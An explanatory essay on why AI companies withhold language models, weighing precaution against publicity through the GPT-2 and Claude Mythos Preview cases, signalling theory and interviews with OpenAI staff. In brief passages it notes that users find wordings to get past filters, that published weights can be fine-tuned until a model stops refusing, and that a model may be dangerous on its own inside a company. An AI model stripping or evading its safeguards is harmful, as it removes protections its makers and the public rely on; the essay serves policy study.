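# Withholding a language model for safety reasons: precaution or publicity?

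## What it means to withhold a language model

A language model is a computer program trained to predict text, which also enables it to write text. To withhold one is to keep a finished model, or some form of access to it, from the public, either temporarily or permanently. The practice became publicly controversial in February 2019, when OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced a model called GPT-2 but published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one maliciously. Some AI researchers thought this "a smart precaution" and others "a publicity stunt", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). AI companies have withheld a number of models since then, and people have continued to offer both explanations, including in April 2026, when the company Anthropic decided against a general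 release of Claude Mythos Preview.

### Weights and access

Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, describes the training of GPT-2 as a guessing game. OpenAI gave the program 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and the program repeatedly predicted the next word. A model of this kind is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a strength expressed as a number. As the program guessed, the training software adjusted those numbers to make better guesses more likely. The numbers are called the model's weights, and the largest version of GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion of them.

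To make a model like GPT-2 write, a user supplies a few opening lines. The program works out how likely each possible next word is, picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI demonstrated this with an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story, inventing Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so the program can write a fluent false news story as easily as a true one. This led to concern about disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose.

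Nearly everything of value in a finished model lies in its weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting weights are a set of files, and anyone who has them can run the model without its maker. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries, write that published weights "cannot be recalled". Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but they cannot delete copies that people have already saved. A company may train its model to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can train it further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. If the maker later corrects a flaw, people who already have the weights don't have to install the correction.

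An application programming interface, or API, leaves the weights on the maker's computers. A customer's software sends in text and gets text back. The maker can therefore change the safety filters, watch how people use the model, revoke a customer's access or switch the system off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these powers with the maker's position after a download, when it can no longer monitor or control the model. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) gave the example of hackers working for foreign states who were using two OpenAI models. Together with Microsoft, the company had detected the hackers and disrupted their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. The company sells API access and had an interest in making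 this argument, but it describes the mechanism correctly.

An API still gives a developer only partial control. Users find wordings that get past the filters, and the developer can't take back text the model has already written. Weights can also leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

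A company that withholds a model can still release it later, but it can't take back weights it has published. That is a reason to wait for anyone unsure how dangerous a model is, though the reason weakens once someone else publishes a model that is just as good.

### The forms that withholding takes

Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, places release methods along a line from fully closed to fully open. Six arrangements short of full openness come up in the disputes over safety:

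- No announcement. Outsiders do not know that the model exists, so examples surface only later. OpenAI's staff were trying out early versions of GPT-2 during 2018, and one senior member told Shevlane of colleagues who urged him not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. The public first heard of the model three months after the vote.
- Announcement without release. The maker describes the model and publishes results but lets nobody outside use it. Solaiman gives the example of Gopher, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind.
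- Internal use only. Employees work with the model and the public does not. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.
- Restricted access. The maker picks the users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.
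- API only. Customers can use the model but never hold its weights. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in this way in June 2020.
- Staged release. The maker publishes larger versions step by step and watches for harm in between. OpenAI put out GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

The forms overlap, and a model can move from one to another. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, and at first only to customers it had approved, so access was both API-only and restricted. Developers can also withhold some parts, such as the training data or the code that would help an outside group rebuild the model, and release the rest.

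Withholding in this broad sense has become ordinary. Solaiman found that limits on access to language models grew more common after GPT-2, especially for large companies' powerful models, and many firms now routinely sell access to their best models while keeping the weights private. The dispute over whether withholding is a publicity stunt starts when a company gives danger as its reason and withholds more than its business would have required anyway.

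Keeping a model from the public is also different from leaving it unused. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) raises the possible concern that companies can use their most capable models to help design and train the next ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model that is dangerous because of what it does on its own, rather than what outsiders ask of it, is also dangerous inside the company.

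### Why a company might do it

On the precaution reading, a company withholds a model because it believes that releasing it would do harm. The case for accepting this explanation rests on the lopsided choice described above and the fact that a new capability has, by definition, no track record. A company can hold this view and still expect the capability to spread eventually. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the most advanced capabilities of the day would one day be widespread, and that a developer could use the time before then to warn the people who would have to deal with them. It compared this to the way security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until defenders have had time to repair it. Some outsiders accept such reasoning in particular cases. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a business analyst who had been impressed by the public successor to Mythos Preview found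 it believable that these models were better at finding and exploiting security holes, and thought the cautious roll-out was justified.

On the publicity reading, the company withholds a model to gain attention, status or sales. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported at the time that François Chollet, the creator of the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called the GPT-2 decision a publicity stunt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) makes the argument about safety documents in general. Companies publish these voluntarily, and OpenAI's account of an alarming episode in the testing of GPT-4 left out the humans' prompts and interventions. The article suggests that companies make a product sound scarier than it is perhaps because this is better advertising than they could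 buy.

Other critics think the companies benefit in a different way. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender says that "unsubstantiated claims of power" draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. According to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, talk of danger helps to keep regulators away and leaves the companies with more control over the technology.

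In a milder version of the publicity reading, a company withholds a model out of real concern but publicizes the decision more than it needs to because it welcomes the attention. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had used staged release for one of its models, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". A company can have different motives for withholding a model and for publicizing that decision, so evidence about one motive does not settle the other.

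At least four further motives can lead to the same act.

A company may fear scandal or a lawsuit more than it fears harm. Bengio and colleagues write that reputational and legal pressure help push developers towards safe deployment, and that it remains unclear who should be liable when someone modifies a published model and misuses it. A company facing these pressures might well withhold a model without saying why, which would look much like caution to outsiders.

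A developer may also lack the computers to serve the model to everyone. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* relays a theory that Mythos was so large and costly to run that Anthropic could not have offered it widely at first. The theory is market talk, but the constraint is common, and a developer looks better citing danger than cost as its reason for withholding a model.

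Withholding a model's technical details can protect a developer's commercial lead as well as guard against misuse. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property next to misuse as reasons for keeping back the details that would let others rebuild the model.

Finally, a company may withhold a model to set a norm. One of OpenAI's senior staff told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 mattered because of possible misuse but was also "a symbolic thing". He expected that researchers would one day have to stop routinely publishing everything, and he wanted to begin while the idea would still "seem like a big joke", so that the habit would exist when it was needed. Neither of the two standard readings fits someone with this motive well, because they are sincere about safety but also want to be noticed so that the norm can spread.

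In practice, companies have mixed motives for withholding a model, and they sometimes admit it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing it. Selling access would pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that few others could have used them anyway. And the company could respond to misuse, which it could not do with a published model "where access cannot be adjusted". If each reason would have been enough by itself, there is no point in asking which was the real one.

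### Why the words do not settle it

A company that sincerely wants to explain why it is withholding a model has to argue that the model can do something harmful and that other available models cannot, because otherwise withholding it would change nothing. In giving a competent warning, the company therefore also claims to be ahead of its competitors. Shevlane observed this in the reception of GPT-2. Many researchers heard OpenAI's account of the risk as an attempt to take credit for a breakthrough, and he explains that a new and powerful capability is often enough both to earn a laboratory the credit and to create the risk.

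Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos Preview is a clear example of how a reason for withholding a model can also advertise it. In the sentence that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes, Anthropic's reason for not making the model generally available is its "large increase in capabilities". A product launch could have cited the same increase. The claim may even be more persuasive as a reason for withholding the model, because buyers are used to doubting a seller's boasts but less used to doubting a seller's reluctance.

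A model can be more capable than its predecessors, at translation for instance, without being meaningfully more dangerous. So a critic can agree that a model is impressive and still disagree with the decision to withhold it.

Withholding a model also prevents other researchers from fully verifying its results, as VentureBeat pointed out about GPT-2. Researchers had only the examples and test scores that OpenAI chose to publish.

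Waiting is of limited help, because if a company holds a model back and no disaster follows, one side will say that the precaution worked and the other that there was never anything to fear. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, a sceptic's commentary, Marcus remarked that Anthropic had put a version of the model on sale two months after calling it too dangerous, and that the world had not ended. Both observations are fair, but Anthropic had added guardrails to that version in the meantime, and a company that had been sincere in April could have acted the same way.

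### Sincerity, danger and effect

People arguing about these cases often conflate three questions: whether the maker was sincere, whether the danger was real, and whether withholding helped. Any combination of answers is possible.

Whether a company was sincere depends on what its people believed when they decided to withhold the model. Later events are only weak evidence of this, because honest people often misjudge new technology. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, which looks back on two years of offering models through its API, reports that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. That counts against the company's forecasts but is only weak evidence about its honesty.

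The useful measure of whether the danger was real is marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which a release raises the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A text generator that writes convincing propaganda adds little risk if propagandists can already get all they want from cheap human writers. Bengio and colleagues also point out a weakness in the measure, which is that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal. Marginal risk depends on the world outside the company and not on the company's motives, so Marcus, who suggests that the alarm over Mythos was good for Anthropic's valuation, and the Stratechery analyst, who thinks that the model was in fact better at breaking into systems, can both be right.

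Whether withholding a model helps depends mostly on how soon others could build the same thing. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might be useful as a precedent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites a rough estimate that the best recent models with published weights trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that holds, a single company that withholds its model gives the public about that much time, and how much the delay helps depends on how defenders use it.

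However, withholding a model also harms people who never meant any harm. The less access a company gives, the less outsiders can study the model and find its faults, and the more power stays with the few firms that can afford to build one. Solaiman treats this as the central tension in every release decision. A company can be sincere, and right about the danger, and still do more harm than good by withholding a model if rivals publish an equivalent within weeks and the researchers who might have prepared defences had no access in the meantime.

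## What evidence would tell the two motives apart

An observation is evidence for one motive over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Philosophers call this rule the law of likelihood, and Hawthorne explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*. The strength of the evidence is the observation's probability under the first motive divided by its probability under the second. If sincere companies and publicity seekers hold press briefings equally often, a briefing is no evidence about motive.

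The following example uses invented numbers. An observer thinks at first that precaution and publicity are equally likely, which means odds of 1 to 1. The observer then learns two things about a company that has withheld a model. It briefed the press, which the observer would expect of 70% of companies acting from precaution and 90% of those seeking publicity. It also gave up a lot of revenue, which the observer would expect of 60% of the precautionary companies and only 15% of the publicity seekers. Multiplying the starting odds by the two ratios gives:

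1 × (0.7 / 0.9) × (0.6 / 0.15) = 1 × 0.78 × 4 ≈ 3.1

The odds are now about 3.1 to 1 for precaution, a probability of 76%. The briefing shifted them slightly towards publicity, but the lost revenue shifted them much further towards precaution.

Two people can agree on how strongly each piece of evidence favours one motive and still disagree about the company's motive, because the result also depends on the starting odds. After the same two observations, a sceptic who began at 4 to 1 for publicity would end at 44% for precaution, and a sympathizer who began at 4 to 1 for precaution would end at 93%.

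Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two observations are independent given the motive, meaning that among companies with the same motive, those that give up revenue are just as likely as the rest to brief the press. That may well be false, since a publicity seeker that has given up revenue would want journalists to know. If every such company held a briefing, the 0.9 would become 1 and the final odds would drop to 2.8 to 1. The error is much larger when one observation repeats another. Someone who counts the lost revenue at 4 to 1, and then counts the chief executive's interview about the lost revenue at another 4 to 1, gets odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%, from a single fact.

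Hawthorne notes that the classical school of statistics rejects the law of likelihood, and *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on the Error Statistics blog, rejects it "as an account of evidence". Some of the law's strictest supporters apply it only to hypotheses that fix an exact probability for each outcome, such as "this coin lands heads 65% of the time". "The company wanted publicity" doesn't fix one, because it covers both companies that would pay a fortune for attention and companies that would pay nothing. The percentages in the example are therefore personal judgements. The arithmetic is still useful because people must commit to those judgements to do it. A sceptic who has written down how often publicity seekers sacrifice revenue can't later dismiss a sacrifice by saying that a cunning publicity seeker would have made one too.

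### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have a theory of which observations should separate honest people from pretenders. They call statements that cost nothing to make "cheap talk". Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such statements can be informative, contrary to the common view that they are worthless. In their example, a firm called Rayco wants to hire Sally but does not know whether her ability is high or low. Suppose Sally would enjoy a demanding job only if she were good at it. She then has no reason to lie, and Rayco can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work, Sally wants the job whatever her ability. She will claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

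A company's statement that its model is too dangerous to release is like Sally's second claim if the company profits from a reputation for powerful models whether or not this one is dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because exaggerating a danger may also frighten customers and invite regulation. Farrell and Rabin describe an intermediate case in which the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. Listeners can then learn roughly, but not precisely, what the speaker knows. Farrell and Rabin suggest starting with the usual meaning of the words and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?"

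A costly act may reveal a motive when talk can't. The classic model is in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973). Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this model, but an amount *y* of it costs the better workers *y*/2 and the others *y*. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker who got that much education would be left with 2 − *y\**, which is less than 1 if *y\** is above 1. A better worker would be left with 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 if *y\** is below 2. So if the employer sets the level at 1.5, the better workers get the education and are left with 1.25, while the weaker ones, who would be left with only 0.5, don't. The employer can then tell the two groups apart by their education.

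The diploma works as a signal because it is harder for one group to earn than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, everyone would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it, however hard it was to earn. A news item from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, describes a newer theory that also attributes honesty to the trade-offs the sender faces rather than to the signal's extravagance.

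The same reasoning applies to a withheld model. Let *R* be the profit the company gives up, *A* what the attention is worth to it, and *H* what it would pay to avoid the harm it expects from a release. A publicity seeker that sees no danger will withhold the model only if *A* is greater than *R*. A company that cares only about the danger will withhold it if *H* is greater than *R*. Withholding therefore separates the two when *R* is greater than *A* but less than *H*. If the model would have earned almost nothing, *R* is close to zero and both companies withhold it, so withholding doesn't reveal the motive. Demanding ever larger sacrifices as proof also has a drawback, since in Spence's model raising *y\** from 1.2 to 1.8 costs the better workers more and gives the employer no new information.

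Political scientists use the same idea to explain how a government can make a threat believable. In 1997 James Fearon distinguished between spending money that can't be recovered and making a public commitment that would be painful to break. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more mechanisms by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether the final cost depends on the sender keeping its word. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. This definition fits public commitments better than money already spent, which is gone whether or not the sender backs down. The last column below applies the four mechanisms to withheld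 models.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | Example for a withheld model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise not to release the model until it passes named tests |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Money spent on outside testing |
| Installment costs | Later, often bit by bit | No | Sales lost in each month that the model stays private |
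| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, it recovers some of the money if it keeps its word | A secure service for approved users, which earns fees if the company sticks to restricted access |

Lost sales are the main cost of withholding a model, and *Decoding Intentions* counts Anthropic's delay of its first Claude chatbot as an installment cost. Quek points out that a sender can stop paying installment costs unless something forces it to continue, so observers have to guess how much it will pay in the end. A company that withholds a model has lost no sales on the day of the announcement and can change its mind a week later. To address this weakness, Quek proposes combining installment costs with tied hands, for instance through a public commitment.

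In experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017, Quek also tested how people respond to the four mechanisms. Participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory, at a cost to X of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then judged whether X would carry out the threat. Reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were small, while sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands did so only when the cost was large.

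These experiments measured what observers believe, and observers can be wrong. In an earlier game experiment by Quek, players with high resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, so the signal was evidence of resolve, but their opponents were just as likely to give in without it as with it.

### Seven tests

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, proposes asking how hard any sign of good intentions is to fake, that is, to send without doing what it stands for. Rosenstock also raises the problem that a sign may lose its meaning once companies know it earns rewards. Seven kinds of evidence, some much easier to fake than others, bear on why a company withheld a model: what it gave up, the attention it sought, what it had said beforehand, what outsiders confirmed, how well the restriction fits the danger, how the company behaved later, and what its private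 records contain.

A large sacrifice is hard to fake, but a company can easily claim to have made one. The cost of withholding a model is the profit it would have brought in, minus whatever the company earns by using the same computers for something else. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* applies this to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing models, and offering Mythos to subscribers who pay a flat fee would have made the shortage much worse. Limiting access may also have protected its prices. Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers, and a rival can't copy a model this way without access to it. Outsiders can rarely see enough of a company's accounts to work out how much it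 sacrificed after such savings. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company gave up the lead in consumer AI by holding back the first Claude, but without figures outsiders can't check that claim. A small sacrifice doesn't prove bad faith, since a sincere company may have had little to lose.

Attention suggests a publicity motive only when it goes beyond what safety required. A company that has found a way to break into common software has to tell the people who maintain that software, and perhaps the government, but it does not have to give a magazine an exclusive. Many acts serve both purposes. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it published a 244-page system card describing the model's abilities and risks, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Researchers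 can examine a document like that, and journalists can write about it. Silence is strong evidence against a publicity motive because a silent company gives up the publicity, although a company can keep quiet officially and let the news leak. But outsiders seldom learn of a model that was withheld in silence. The cases people argue about are mostly ones that the company announced, so they probably make withholding look more like a bid for publicity than it usually is.

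A company's motive for withholding a model is easier to judge if the company named the danger, and its conditions for release, before it built the model. If its policy rules out selling any model that can do a certain thing, and a later model turns out to be able to do it, then the company is keeping its promise by withholding that model. A company seeking publicity would have had to plan the episode long in advance without knowing how the model would turn out. It could meet a vague promise much more easily. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on pledges they made to the US government. One was a general commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", which a company met if it empowered a team that it explicitly named. Conditions that appear only after the decision are weaker evidence, but outsiders can still hold the company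 to them.

Outside confirmation is better evidence about the danger than about the motive. The entry *Cheap Talk* in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* lists asking additional experts as one remedy for a biased adviser, and independent testers can serve as those experts for a withheld model. A company that knows its warning is hollow has reason to keep testers out, so inviting them in is some evidence of sincerity. But testers would also confirm the warning of a publicity seeker whose model really is dangerous, and they would contradict a sincere company that had misjudged its model. Confirmation is hard to fake if the testers choose their own methods and can publish whatever they find, but easier if the company picks the testers and edits the report. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) examined eight public release documents and the companies' safety policies,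 and observes that the evidence most critical to a decision may stay inside the company even when it publishes at length.

Another test is whether the company withheld the thing that would do the damage. A company that fears strangers will run a model without supervision has reason to keep the weights private, but it should also withhold instructions for rebuilding the model. If it fears what the model might do on its own, restricting only public access is a poor fit. A company worried about attacks on software should favour the people who maintain important software, including volunteers who can't pay. Stratechery notes that limiting Mythos to a small number of firms also limited it to firms with plenty of money and a willingness to spend it. Those may also be the firms with the most software to defend, so the choice is consistent with both precaution and publicity. Passing this test proves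 little, because a publicity seeker can easily copy the restrictions of a more careful company. Restrictions that don't fit the stated danger are stronger evidence, though they can also result from confusion or haste.

It also matters what a company does later, when a competitor releases a similar model or when there is a lot of money to be made. Following a competitor's release is weak evidence against sincerity, because withholding has then lost most of its point and a sincere company may well give up too. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic changed a commitment to delay dangerous models so that it applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead. Critics took this as proof that competition had beaten caution, but a sincere company could have made the same change. A better test is what the company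 does when there is demand for the model but no competing release. If it releases the model as soon as demand appears, with the danger unchanged and its own conditions unmet, then the stated reason was probably not the real one. Marcus points out that Anthropic put a version of Mythos on sale just as its customers had begun to limit their spending on AI. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but the case is less clear because Anthropic had added guardrails. A company that was faking caution would have to keep turning down money for years to pass this test. However, the evidence arrives late, and by then the company may have new managers or may have sincerely changed its mind.

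Records that a company did not write for the public are usually the best evidence and the hardest to get. An engineer who warns a colleague about a model wants the colleague to act on correct information, so the engineer has no reason to lie. Sworn testimony and filings for investors are also useful because lying in them can lead to prosecution. Spence distinguishes signals, which the sender can alter, from indices, which the sender can't. An old message that a court has already obtained is close to being an index.

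Each type of record has its own weakness. Employees know that their messages may come out in a lawsuit, and some write with that in mind. Lawyers list every risk they can think of in securities filings because disclosure protects the company, so a line there about dangerous models doesn't show that anyone was worried. Testimony often comes years after the event. Private assurances can also be a sales pitch. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with people who worry about AI risk, includes a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and that the company later released models at the frontier. If the claim is right, the leaders gave that impression to people they wanted to win over. Interviews like those that Shevlane conducted between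 2019 and 2021 fall between private records and public statements. They weren't press releases, but the people he asked about GPT-2 already knew how the public had received it.

### When a company has both motives

A company can easily have both motives, although the arithmetic at the start of this section treats precaution and publicity as competing explanations. When both are present, it is more useful to ask which of them the decision depended on. Would the company have withheld the model if nobody would ever hear about it? Would it have withheld the model if it had seen no danger?

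| Withheld even in secret? | Withheld even if it saw no danger? | What explains the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Precaution, with any publicity as a bonus |
| No | Yes | Publicity, with the danger as a pretext |
| Yes | Yes | Either motive was enough, or a third one was, such as a shortage of computers |
| No | No | The company needed both reasons |

A company in the bottom row acts partly from precaution and partly for publicity. It might have thought the danger too small to justify losing sales, but withheld the model because it also expected good publicity. Someone who withholds a model to set a norm, as one of OpenAI's senior staff wanted to do with GPT-2, also belongs there, because setting a norm requires an audience, and a norm of withholding models makes sense only if they are dangerous or could become so.

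A company's motive can't be observed directly, but its other decisions provide evidence. If it has held back other models and this became known only by accident, it probably would have withheld this one without publicity too. If it routinely releases equally impressive models that it considers harmless, it probably withheld this one because of the danger. A company that keeps all its best models private for commercial reasons would have withheld this one anyway, so the danger it cites explains little about the decision.

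Both questions also rest on the assumption that a company has a single motive. Safety researchers may want to withhold a model because it frightens them, while the marketing department agrees because the announcement will be good for business, and the engineers are relieved because they don't have enough chips to serve it. Each group could honestly give different answers to the two questions. What the company would have done depends on who had the power to stop the release, and outsiders can usually learn that only from internal records.

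## GPT-2: what OpenAI held back in 2019 and why

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*. Its seven authors included Jack Clark, who headed OpenAI's policy team, and Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive. With the post, OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text, and the smallest of the model's four versions, which had 124 million weights, though OpenAI first reported 117 million. OpenAI withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the text of the eight million web pages used to train the model.

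The full model had more than ten times as many weights as its predecessor, GPT, and was trained on more than ten times as much text. OpenAI reported that it usually took a few tries to get a good passage. On subjects that people often write about online, such as Brexit or the singer Miley Cyrus, about half of its attempts were reasonable. On technical subjects it could do badly, and it sometimes made basic mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water. Its better passages read like real journalism. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reprinted an example in which GPT-2 was given opening lines about a theft of nuclear material from a train in Cincinnati. It turned them into a news report with a statement from an invented US energy secretary.

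OpenAI wrote that it could imagine people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It added that synthetic text, along with fake images, audio and video, was making disinformation campaigns cheaper. These were forecasts, and OpenAI reported no experiment in the post on whether readers believed the model's news stories or whether a propagandist would find them useful. It came closest to testing a misuse when it trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, so that the model could write a review with a chosen star rating for a chosen type of product.

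OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It promised to return to the subject in six months but didn't say what would have to happen before it released the rest.

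Withholding the full model only partly addressed the danger OpenAI described. People who wanted to misuse the model couldn't download it, but the paper explained how OpenAI had built it. The post even explained how OpenAI chose the training data, by collecting pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had at least three points of approval. A group with enough money and skill could follow the same method. Publishing it makes little sense if OpenAI wanted to keep the technology secret, but more sense if it wanted to slow the spread a little or start a debate about publication.

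OpenAI put few restrictions on the small model. Shevlane reports that the lab used a standard open licence and added a line asking people to use GPT-2 "responsibly" and to label what they made with it. He doubts that the line created any legal duty, and he knows of no attempt to enforce it.

### The press briefing

Before the announcement, OpenAI emailed information about GPT-2 to selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing until a set time. Because of the embargo, many stories came out on the same day. The Next Web described such agreements as normal practice. According to the digital-rights group EFF, OpenAI also gave a few journalists access to the full model before it published the research. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model but he knew of no researchers who had.

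Many headlines were about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI had not called the model dangerous in its post, and its representatives later said they had not meant to give journalists that impression. They had been unsure whether GPT-2 was safe, and were more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2. The Next Web blamed much of the confusion on the email, half of which was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI systems. A journalist who read both halves could easily conclude that OpenAI knew the model was harmful.

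CSET later observed that the decision not to publish the full model attracted more attention than the quality of the model's writing. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, and that some saw no reason for the decision except a wish for media attention.

OpenAI did have unselfish reasons to want an audience. It had written that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online, and that governments should monitor the effects of AI more systematically. An employee whom Shevlane calls Robin told him that AI researchers were a "key part of the solution to the publishing question", but perhaps not the people who had to solve the whole problem of misuse. A press briefing is a sensible way to reach people outside AI research.

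The order in which people got access is harder to explain. If OpenAI could let reporters try the full model without losing control of the weights, it could have offered the same to language researchers and specialists in disinformation. Their opinions would have made the warning more credible or shown that it was exaggerated. The briefing is therefore moderate evidence that OpenAI wanted attention, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted it for itself or for the problem.

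### The decision inside OpenAI

The best evidence on this point comes from Shevlane's interviews with OpenAI staff, mainly Robin, who worked on the policy team, and a senior employee he calls Cameron.

OpenAI had considered publishing less before it finished GPT-2. In 2018, academics and OpenAI employees published a report on the malicious use of AI, in which they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold work for security reasons. One co-author, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" on such questions and that acting on them is harder. Soon afterward, OpenAI adopted a charter in which it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Shevlane knew of no other prominent AI laboratory making this argument publicly at the time.

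OpenAI published the charter almost a year before it announced GPT-2, so it can't have invented the principle to promote that model. This favours the precaution reading, but only slightly, because the charter did not specify which abilities would lead OpenAI to withhold a model.

During 2018, OpenAI's employees tried out GPT-2 as it developed. Cameron described it to people as "deep fakes for text", after the faked videos then in the news, and asked whether it was something to worry about. Many were worried, and some advised him to wait until after the midterm elections, but he remembers people generally being confused, himself included. Another interviewee at OpenAI mentioned the misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections, and that GPT-2 would write completely untrue stories.

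The concern grew as the model improved. Around December 2018 or January 2019, Cameron sat in an airport using GPT-2 on his laptop to write fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He was struck by how good it had become. He posted examples for his colleagues on Slack and told them how many attempts each had taken, so that they wouldn't think he had picked only the best. He told Shevlane that this "got people to freak out a lot more", although he had not been trying to alarm them.

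This alarm came from reading the text, not from any study of how people might use it. OpenAI's staff were well placed to see that GPT-2 wrote much better than earlier programs, but they knew less about propaganda. Robin acknowledged this, telling Shevlane that nobody in the AI community "has a clue" how to think about whether such a system could, for example, help topple governments in East Africa, so OpenAI was consulting disinformation experts.

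OpenAI had motives besides fear of misuse. Cameron was the senior employee who called the decision partly "symbolic", and Robin agreed that there was "some symbolism" in it. Cameron also said that OpenAI had expected a bad reaction: "we weren't naive about how badly this would pan out". He came to see the publicity as a way to make other laboratories more careful. In his view, OpenAI had "changed the press dynamics" by drawing so much attention to possible harms that other companies could no longer present a new AI system as simply good news. The publicity could also have benefited OpenAI.

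Competition with Google affected the timing of OpenAI's announcement. On 29 January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a related language model design, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting potential applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI read the post and concluded that Google would soon have a similar model and would not hold it back or discuss the risks. Cameron recalled thinking, "We should try and frame this." OpenAI announced GPT-2 about two weeks after Google's post.

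Either publicity or precaution would explain OpenAI's haste to announce GPT-2 first. Cameron's remark about being first is the strongest evidence in the interviews for the publicity reading, because it makes OpenAI sound like a company seeking credit. But the precaution also depended on being first, since withholding GPT-2 would have achieved little once Google had published something equivalent. Cameron said that he wanted to frame a discussion of risk that he thought Google was trying to "bury".

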